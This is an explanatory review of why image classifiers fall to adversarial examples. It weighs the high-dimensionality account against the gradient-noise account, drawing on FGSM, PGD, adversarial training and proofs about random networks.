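# Gradient noise and high dimensionality as explanations of adversarial examples in image classifiers

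## What has to be explained, and the two explanations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, while a person sees no relevant change. Researchers have known of adversarial examples since 2013 and have not eliminated them. They have studied them mostly in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "dog" or "truck". *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published networks trained specifically to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most resistant network classified 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker could shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The best ordinary network classified 99.5% of unaltered images correctly.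 The 75.28% figure is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated size limit. The attack used was AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods.

Researchers still disagree about why such small changes matter so much. One explanation is that an image has so many pixels that thousands of tiny effects, each harmless alone, add up to a large one. Another is that the network reacts to pixel changes that have nothing to do with the class, and the attacker exploits this sensitivity. The two explanations are compatible because they concern different factors of a single product, and writing out that product makes much of the argument clearer.

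### Images, perturbations and their size

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of n brightness values, where n is the input dimension, and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A colour image has three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger networks, has n = 150,528. The handwritten digits in MNIST, used in many early experiments, are greyscale and have n = 784. Below, "per pixel" means per brightness value.

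A perturbation, written δ, is the list of n changes that the attacker adds to the image x. There are three common ways to measure it. The max norm is the largest single change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. For example, the perturbation (0.01, −0.02, 0.02) has max norm 0.02, L2 norm 0.03 and L1 norm 0.05.

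The attacker can change the image only within a size limit, ε. In the max norm, the attacker can change all n input values at once, each by at most ε.

### The discovery and the first guess

The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), though several groups found the same fragility independently that year, as Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) point out. Given an image and a wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation in L2 norm that makes the network return that label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated one by using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's error on the wrong label. They adjusted the weight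 to get the smallest perturbation that worked.

The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. They altered a set of pictures that AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, had classified correctly, and it then classified them as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values.

In their most informative experiment, they split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three small networks, A and B on one half and C on the other. A and C had the same layer sizes, and B had different ones. They made perturbations to fool A and fed the altered test digits to all three networks. The table gives the share of digits that each network got wrong, with perturbation size measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel.

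| Change to the test digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made against A, size 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Made against A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might sit in low-probability "pockets". Ordinary test images would almost never fall into one, but nearly every image would have one next to it, because the pockets would be dense in the way that the rational numbers are dense among the reals. They described the function a network learns as fairly discontinuous. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summed up the early speculation as "extreme nonlinearity" and rejected it in favour of the argument that many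 tiny changes add up. Goodfellow's plain-language article *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* lists the nonlinearity idea among popular myths.

The 2013 measurements already fit poorly with the guess that extreme nonlinearity causes adversarial examples. Three of the MNIST classifiers had no hidden layers and computed their scores as weighted sums of the pixels. The most lightly regularised of these reached 0% accuracy at an average distortion of 0.062, while two networks with hidden layers reached it at 0.058 and 0.065. If the guess were right, the linear classifier should have been much harder to fool.

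### Four facts

Any explanation has to start from how tiny the changes are. A limit of 8/255 is large by the field's standards, and the AlexNet perturbations were several times smaller.

It must also explain why random noise of the same size barely changes the error rate in the table. Even noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger than the adversarial perturbations and enough to make the digits hardly readable, left 51% of them correctly classified. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the shortest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer with the perturbation needed in a random direction. For a linear classifier with n input dimensions, the random perturbation is longer by a factor of about √n, up to a constant factor and with high probability. The same holds for a nonlinear classifier if its decision boundary, the surface on which two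 classes tie, curves gently enough, and the paper's estimates closely fitted the deep networks of the day. The factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for the larger photograph. It falls to just ten if an attacker can search a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions.

An explanation must also account for transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network fools another. Network C shared no training digits with network A, yet enlarged perturbations made for A fooled C 43% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each network has its own accidental flaws. But at their original size, the same perturbations fooled C on only 5.9% of digits, compared with 2.4% for noise, so an explanation that predicted complete transfer would also be wrong.

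Finally, the perturbations look like noise to people. This is true even for a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the most damaging perturbation for that classifier and found nothing in it that a person would connect with either digit. But perturbations that look like noise can still influence people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, when neither obviously did. People's choices shifted in the direction that the perturbation pushed the networks, by roughly three to seven percentage points, and they shifted even with perturbations as small as 2 steps out of 255. So the fourth fact is only about how perturbations look under normal viewing. The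 two explanations disagree about whether perturbations contain anything relevant to the class.

### The input gradient and the first-order estimate

The loss, L, measures how wrong a network's answer is. In the usual version it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so an attacker wants to raise it. The input gradient, g, is the list of n rates at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. (One can also take the gradient of a class score, and some experiments do.) For a small perturbation, the change in loss is roughly each rate times the matching pixel change, summed over the image:

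L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Now impose a max-norm limit of ε. Each term is largest when its pixel moves the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss: up where the rate is positive, down where it is negative. Every term then equals ε times the absolute value of the rate, and nothing cancels. The total is

largest increase in loss ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. The perturbation that achieves it is the one used in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues built on their argument. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the estimate as one case of a general rule; with a limit on the L2 norm, for example, the L2 norm of the gradient takes the place of the L1 norm.

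Since a sum of n numbers is n times their average, the estimate is also

largest increase in loss ≈ ε × n × (average absolute gradient per pixel)

In an invented but realistic example, ε is 8/255 and every gradient entry for a CIFAR-10 image has absolute size 0.03. Moving one pixel value by ε changes the loss by less than 0.001. Moving all 3,072 in the worst directions raises the loss by about 2.9, which divides the probability of the correct class by 18. If a coin toss decides each direction, the changes mostly cancel. The loss then typically changes by about 0.05, which changes the probability by about 5% of its value. The worst-case change is √n times the typical random change, the same factor that Fawzi and colleagues found by geometry.

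The estimate treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels, which is exact only for infinitely small changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found in their experiments that the straight-line part dominates at realistic sizes. But in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, and that the match with the gradient weakened as perturbations grew. The estimate is a good guide to the vulnerability that comes from the straight-line part, but there may be other vulnerability that it misses.

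### Two factors, two explanations

The first explanation, high dimensionality, is that n is large. Even if every entry of the gradient is small and reflects something real about the class, enough of them will sum to a large number. The second explanation is that gradient noise, the part of the input gradient that carries no information about the class, makes up so much of the average that a network without it would be far harder to fool. If three quarters of the average in the example above were noise, removing it would cut the worst-case increase from 2.9 to about 0.7, and the attack would halve the probability of the correct class instead of dividing it by 18.

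Both claims could be true. Useless sensitivity does more damage spread over 150,000 values than over 784, as long as its size per pixel stays the same. The dispute is over which factor is decisive. If it is the number of pixels, removing noise from the gradient will not help much unless this also makes the gradient smaller. But if noise is decisive, removing it could in principle let a network handle large images safely.

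The two factors are not independent, because the average can shrink as images grow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observe that if it shrank in proportion to 1/n, the product would stay constant and image size would not matter. The high-dimensionality explanation therefore needs a reason why the average does not fall that fast. The gradient-noise explanation needs a test for whether a component carries no information about the class, because a component that looks like static to a person may still help to predict the label of a new image, and then it is not noise.

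Researchers have proposed other explanations too. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists, among others, the effect of summing over many dimensions, noisy and poorly aligned input gradients, predictive but fragile features of the data, and inputs that lie away from natural images. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one disturbs others. Evidence that input size matters also does not establish why it matters. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that attacks get easier as the resolution of the same pictures rises, but left open whether the geometry of the data or the design of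 the networks is responsible.

### What "gradient noise" covers

"Gradient noise" covers several accounts, and no single group of researchers defends them all. Some trace the noise to training, which may leave the gradient poorly controlled away from the training images. Others trace it to the network's design, particularly pooling and striding, the operations that shrink an image as it passes through the layers. *Feature Visualization* (2017) connected the resulting fine-grained patterns with adversarial examples early on, while *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) studied them to get better pictures of which pixels a network relies on. One account can be wrong even if another is right, because a network with different pooling could still have noise left over from training.

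The term can also be misread in two ways. In most of machine learning, "gradient noise" means the random variation that arises because training computes its gradient from a small batch of examples at a time. That gradient is taken with respect to the weights, the network's adjustable parameters, and its noise averages out over more data. Here, the noise is in the input gradient of a trained network. It is a real sensitivity of the network rather than a measurement error, so in an ordinary network, computing the gradient twice on the same image gives the same result.

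Gradient noise can also be confused with the effect of defences that hide the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several of these, including defences that randomise the network or its input so that the attacker's gradient becomes random. Such a defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient but can leave the network just as sensitive as before. Gradient noise, as the term is used here, is useful to an attacker, who gains as much from an irrelevant sensitivity as from a relevant one of the same size.

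### PGD and adversarial training

Nearly all the experiments use two procedures. The projected gradient descent attack (PGD) computes the input gradient, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the size limit if necessary, and repeats. FGSM is its one-step version. Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was missing much stronger perturbations by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they regard PGD as close to the best attack that uses only gradients.

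Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples made against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as finding the weights that minimise the average loss, where the loss on each image is the largest that any permitted perturbation can cause. In practice, PGD generates the perturbations, a training step adjusts the weights, and the process repeats with new perturbations. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried.

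Adversarial training is directly linked to the first-order estimate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and max-norm adversarial images amounts to adding a penalty of ε/2 times the L1 norm of the input gradient. With n fixed, that penalty reduces the average size of the gradient per pixel, whether or not its entries are informative. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) describes the gradients of ordinary networks as noisier and those of adversarially trained networks as loosely resembling the input image. That fits the gradient-noise explanation, but a smaller gradient would reduce the damage even if it were just as noisy.

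## Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's argument that many tiny changes add up

The case for high dimensionality as an explanation of adversarial examples starts with a calculation about linear classifiers, which Goodfellow and colleagues presented in 2014 and then applied to deep networks.

### From pixel precision to a large sum

An ordinary image file stores each brightness value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so it loses any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should not respond to differences too small for the file to store. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected that, where the classes are well separated, an image and a perturbed copy would get the same label if every change was smaller than that precision. Because this condition limits the largest change, they measured perturbations in the max norm.

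A linear classifier violates the expectation. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, so its score, apart from a constant, is the dot product

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Adding a perturbation gives

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

and the attacker controls only the last term. The first-order estimate applies again, with weights in place of gradient entries: the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. For a linear score this is exact at any ε. Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

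The table shows two cases, with the values of ε that Goodfellow and colleagues used for digits and for a photograph. The weights are invented, and all have the same absolute value.

| | Digit | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension n | 784 | 150,528 |
| Largest change ε | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Average absolute weight m | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Worst-case shift, ε·m·n | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Typical shift with random signs, ε·m·√n | 0.35 | 0.027 |

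In the photograph, each pixel value moves the score by 0.00007, but together they move it by more than 10. The effect of such a shift depends on the score before the attack. Suppose a two-class classifier turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 5 then means 99.3% confidence in the first class. Lowering the score by 9.8 cuts that confidence to 0.8%, while lowering it by 0.35 leaves it at about 99%.

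The max norm of the perturbation stays at ε as the number of pixels, n, increases, but the shift grows in proportion to n. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside a picture). The classifier responds to the faint pattern that lines up with its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger patterns. Growth in proportion to n assumes that the average size of the weights stays fixed as n increases. If it shrank in proportion to 1/√n, the shift would grow only in proportion to √n.

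This arithmetic also works when the weights are not noisy. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, give an example in which every weight is informative. Their artificial images contain one bright line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in first-class images and darker by a in second-class images. No weighted sum of the pixels can separate the classes by the direction of the line. But the sum of all pixels depends on the overall brightness, so a classifier with equal weights gets every image right. An attacker can defeat it by shifting each pixel by a. For images of 50 by 50 pixels, the paper sets a to 0.002, about half a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

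Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved that no perfectly accurate linear classifier can be more robust on this task. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can be more robust. For images of 2 by 2 pixels, they constructed one that detects the direction of the line, and fooling it takes a perturbation of L2 norm 0.71, however small a is. They attributed adversarial examples to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. The example is contrived, but it shows that small effects can add up to a misclassification without any gradient noise.

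### Why random noise does so little

Random signs make most of the contributions cancel, which produces the √n gap already described, a factor of 28 for the digit in the table. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved a gap of this order for linear classifiers and measured it on one that separates handwritten 4s from 5s. With every image scaled to an L2 norm of 1, a worst-case perturbation changed the classifier's answer at an average length of 0.08. Random noise needed an average length of 0.97, about that of the image itself, to change the answer in 1% of samples. The ratio is 12, which is smaller than 28 but within the range of about 9 to 30 that their theorem allows for a 1% threshold.

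In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on deep networks by restricting the attacker to combinations of k randomly chosen directions and searching for the shortest perturbation that still changed the network's label. If the decision boundary were flat, this perturbation should be √(n/k) times as long as the shortest one overall. They tested small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones, VGG-F and VGG-19, on photographs, with 1,000 images for each. The average length was within 10% of the prediction in every case, even when k was only 1% of n, so an attacker does not need the single best direction. They also built a perturbation entirely out of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the network labelled the resulting picture a pineapple.

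The same relation can be used in reverse, to infer nearby adversarial examples from errors in noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a linear classifier that gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per input value. The nearest error is then at an L2 distance of 0.23 from the original image, however many input values there are, but the noisy copies get farther away as that number grows. With three input values, a typical copy is 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

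Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues concluded that ordinary adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from the networks' errors in noise, so explaining them doesn't require a strangely shaped boundary. This leaves open why networks make those errors in noise.

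Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, derived a limit on how often noise can succeed. Let a flat boundary lie at distance d from an image, and let the noise move the image to a random point within distance r. The chance that the answer changes is at most

½ × (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise that reaches ten times as far as the boundary, this is about one in ten million.

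Sutton and colleagues found the same contrast in real networks. For ResNet50, a standard photograph classifier, a gradient attack succeeded on 94.2% of images. They gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the successful attack, and at least one of these changed the answer for only 2.5% of the images. For two-class networks on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer dimensions, the share was about 41%, much more than the 0.02% that the formula allows for 2,000 attempts. The mismatch may come from how they measured d, because they searched for the boundary along a single gradient direction and could have missed a nearer point. If the boundary were 30% nearer than they measured, the formula would allow about half the images to change. Because the formula is so sensitive to d, it supports the general pattern better than any exact rate.

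The gap also depends on typical images keeping some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues proved that when there is no margin between two classes, random noise keeps changing a fixed share of answers however large n becomes. A small margin can therefore make a classifier look safe in tests with random noise, which almost never crosses it, even though an attacker can cross it easily.

### The fast gradient sign method

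Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. The widely used ReLU unit returns a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several weighted sums. Both functions are made of linear pieces. Older networks use S-shaped sigmoid units, but their designers usually try to keep these in the middle of the curve, which is almost straight.

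If the loss is nearly linear around an image, the input gradient takes over the role of the weights, and the best perturbation under a max-norm limit is

δ = ε × sign(g)

where sign(g) is +1 for each positive entry of the gradient and −1 for each negative one. This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient, which backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, obtains in a single pass back through the network. The L-BFGS search of 2013 had to solve a separate optimisation problem for every image. FGSM also ignores how large each gradient entry is, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves just as far as the most influential one.

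With ε set to 0.007, FGSM changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. This ε corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, once pixel values are converted to GoogLeNet's number scale. The table gives the results of the paper's larger tests, including confidence where the paper reports it. Confidence is the average probability that a classifier gave to its wrong answers.

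| Classifier | Images | ε | Error after FGSM | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Generative network | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
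| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Logistic regression is the clearest case because it is a linear classifier for two classes, so FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s and 99% of the altered ones. The softmax classifier extends the same idea to ten classes, with one weighted sum for each.

An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, far coarser than the precision of any image file, so the opening argument about precision does not cover the MNIST results. Goodfellow and colleagues instead defended the value on the grounds that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 value of 0.1 applies to rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not directly comparable with the 8/255 of later work.

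The large steps make the experiment a stricter test of linearity. If the loss curved sharply within that distance, a single step based on the gradient at the original image would seldom succeed. Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε in both directions for an image of a 4 and tracked the class scores of a maxout network. The scores changed along visibly straight segments, and wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against the earlier idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered through the input space. On the linear view, they fill broad regions, because a long enough step in any direction with a positive dot product with the gradient produces one.

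### Rival explanations and a classifier that loses confidence

The last three rows of the table come from tests of other ideas. One was that a network would resist adversarial examples if it had learned what real digits look like, rather than only how to tell them apart. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative network that models the images themselves. It misclassified only 0.88% of unaltered digits, but FGSM raised its error rate to 97.5%. The researchers acknowledged that some other kind of generative training might still help.

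Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also tested the idea that each network has its own quirks, which averaging would cancel out. They trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. Perturbations aimed at the whole group gave it an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations aimed at just one member still gave 87.9%. If most of each network's gradient were noise independent of the others', averaging twelve networks would shrink that noise by a factor of about 3.5, and a perturbation made for one member would have little effect on the other eleven. The high error rate from attacking one member is therefore strong evidence against independent noise as the explanation, but not against noise that all twelve networks share because they have the same design and training data.

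RBF (radial basis function) networks behaved differently. An RBF unit responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre, and its response fades with distance in every direction. FGSM still made the RBF network misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks naturally immune in the sense that they lose confidence when fooled, although a network that misclassifies more than half the images is not immune by the usual measure of robust accuracy. The RBF network has the same 784 inputs as the others, so confident mistakes depend on how a network responds to its inputs as well as on how many it has.

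Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar contrast when they fed 10,000 images of pure noise to several MNIST classifiers, counting an error whenever a classifier gave some digit a probability above 50%. An ordinary maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The linear softmax classifier made errors on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. This fits the linear account, since a linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and every deeper RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tried had a high error on its own training set if it was nonlinear enough to resist the attack. They saw a conflict between making networks easy to train and making them hard to fool, and hoped that better training methods would eventually remove it.

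### Training on perturbed images

A large enough network with a hidden layer can keep its output constant around each training image and still produce different outputs for different images, which a linear classifier cannot do. Ordinary training does not encourage this, so Goodfellow and colleagues applied adversarial training to a maxout network, using an equal mix of clean digits and FGSM examples. Its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on clean digits also fell, to an average of 0.78% over five runs, compared with 0.94% for the original, smaller network. The new network's average confidence on the adversarial examples it misclassified was still 81.4%.

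Training with random noise did not protect networks as adversarial training did. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one control network with ε randomly added or subtracted at every pixel, and another with a random amount between −ε and ε added. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, about the same as without any noise. This is because random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed set of weights, so it rarely points in the direction in which the network is weakest. Sutton and colleagues likewise found on CIFAR-10 that even strong noise in training barely reduced vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy. Ford and colleagues, however, found that training with Gaussian noise did increase the average distance to the nearest error. The findings are compatible, since errors can move farther away and still be within reach of an attack as large as ε = 0.25.

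Simply penalising large weights did not work either. For logistic regression, one can write out exactly what adversarial training does. Let s be the score and y the correct label, coded as +1 or −1. Ordinary training minimises log(1 + e^(−y·s)). The worst perturbation lowers y·s by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, so adversarial training minimises

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y·s))

where ‖w‖₁ is that L1 norm. The extra term fades once the classifier gets an image right by a comfortable margin. A standard L1 penalty on the weights, known as L1 weight decay, never fades in this way. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied one to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of 0.0025 was already so strong that the error on the training set stuck above 5%. Adversarial training had worked well with an ε a hundred times larger. Weaker penalties let the network learn but did not improve its accuracy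 on new digits.

The weights of the adversarially trained network also became more localised and easier to interpret. One would expect this if training had removed sensitivity to irrelevant changes in the input, though the evidence is a visual comparison of a few units.

The 17.9% figure measures resistance only to the one-step attack used in training, a limitation that later work exposed. *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network's accuracy against PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while its accuracy against FGSM rises rapidly. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM on a collection of object photographs had almost no robustness to PGD. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) credits the 2014 paper with the first adversarial training method but describes the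 multi-step version as the standard that replaced it.

It is unknown whether the 2014 network had this flaw. Examples made against the original network fooled the 2014 network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made against the 2014 network itself (17.9%). A misleading gradient could produce that pattern, but the difference is small. The result shows that training can remove most of the damage done by one FGSM step, but the damage from stronger attacks was not measured.

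### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

Broad adversarial regions make it likely that an example made for one network will fool another, but they do not explain why different networks also tend to choose the same wrong class. To explain this, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that ordinary networks all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same training data. Such a classifier learns roughly the same weights from different subsets of the data, because otherwise it would not generalise to new images. The perturbations that exploit those weights would then be roughly the same for every network.

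To test this, they made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. On the examples that the maxout network misclassified, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Most of that difference arose because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. A fairer comparison uses only the examples that both the maxout network and the classifier being compared with it misclassified. On these, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

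The first figure is good evidence that a linear classifier predicts many of a deep network's mistakes. The second is harder to interpret. Two classifiers choosing independently and evenly among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, so even a classifier built to be nonlinear agreed far more often than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network also has a strong linear component. It could equally mean that some digits resemble each other, so that almost any classifier would be most likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues said only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, and that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

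If deep networks resemble a linear classifier, perturbations made against a linear classifier should fool them. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried this in 2013 with MNIST training digits and two networks with hidden layers. Perturbations of size 0.1 fooled the two networks on 35.9% and 27.3% of digits, whereas random noise of the same size fooled them on none. But perturbations of size 0.062, made against a more lightly regularised linear classifier, fooled them on only 2% and 3.9%. The networks do resemble a linear classifier, but not closely enough to explain transfer at the smallest sizes.

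### A sufficient cause or the main cause

Goodfellow and colleagues say in their introduction that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the linear nature of neural networks is the "primary cause" of their vulnerability.

The arithmetic proves the first claim, provided the weights do not shrink too fast as the number of inputs grows. A linear classifier with enough inputs has adversarial examples whenever ε·m·n exceeds the margin by which it classifies an image correctly, even if it has no other flaw. This refuted the view that adversarial examples could only come from something exotic about deep networks.

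The second claim, about actual deep networks, has indirect support. FGSM works on these networks, their scores appear to change linearly as the input moves in the direction of attack, and a linear classifier predicts many of their mistakes. These results are what one would expect if linearity were the main cause, but they don't measure how much of the vulnerability would remain without the linear part.

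The experiments also cannot show how much of m is noise, because FGSM exploits irrelevant and informative weights equally.

Researchers still disagree about the stronger claim. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) call the linear account foundational, but object that it does not easily explain why attacks that take many small steps, such as PGD, succeed more often than single-step FGSM.

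## Whether deep networks are linear enough for the argument

The argument that many tiny changes add up is exact for a linear classifier. Deep networks are not linear, but the argument still works if the network stays close to its linear approximation over the distance the attacker has to move the input.

### How far the straight line must hold

Take a network with a single output, f(x), which assigns an image to one class when the output is positive and to another when it is negative. The L2 norm of its input gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖, is the slope of the output in its steepest direction. If f were exactly linear, the shortest perturbation that brings the output to zero would run along the gradient, and its length would be

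flip distance = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

An output of 2 and a slope of 4, for example, give a flip distance of 0.5.

If f is curved, the straight-line prediction is wrong by at most the length of the perturbation times the largest change in the gradient along the way. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) use this bound to derive the condition the argument needs, which is that the gradient changes by much less than its own length within roughly the flip distance of x. A step slightly longer than the flip distance then changes the network's answer, regardless of how the network behaves farther away. ReLU networks can meet this condition even though their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, as long as the jumps add up to a small change.

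### Why networks with random weights meet the condition

The clearest proofs concern networks that nobody has trained. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with k hidden units and random weights:

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)) / √k

Here ψ is the activation function, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and each entry of the weight vector wᵢ is a random number of typical size 1/√n. The input is scaled to length √n, so a typical pixel value has size 1.

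Each product wᵢ·x then adds up n terms of random sign and size about 1/√n, which mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. The contributions of the k hidden units mostly cancel in the same way, so the output is also typically about 1 in size, however large n and k are. The gradient combines the vectors wᵢ, each of length about 1, and its length is also roughly constant. The flip distance is therefore roughly constant, while the image has length √n. For smooth activations, the gradient changes at a rate of about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it hardly changes over the flip distance.

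The attacker's step is therefore about 1/√n as long as the image. For a photograph with 150,528 values, that ratio is 1/388, so a mid-grey pixel changes by about a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, up to a constant factor. The cause is the same √n gap that makes random noise weak. The image is effectively a random direction relative to random weights, so its contributions mostly cancel and the output is small, whereas the attacker's perturbation lines up with the weights, so its contributions add up.

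Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Their proof needs the gradient to stay large, but not constant. Near the image, too few units switch off to bring the gradient close to zero, so an attacker who keeps following it must eventually change the sign of the output. But the proof also needs every layer to be far narrower than the one before. Later theorems relaxed this requirement. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the upper limit on width by showing only that the output is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the image.

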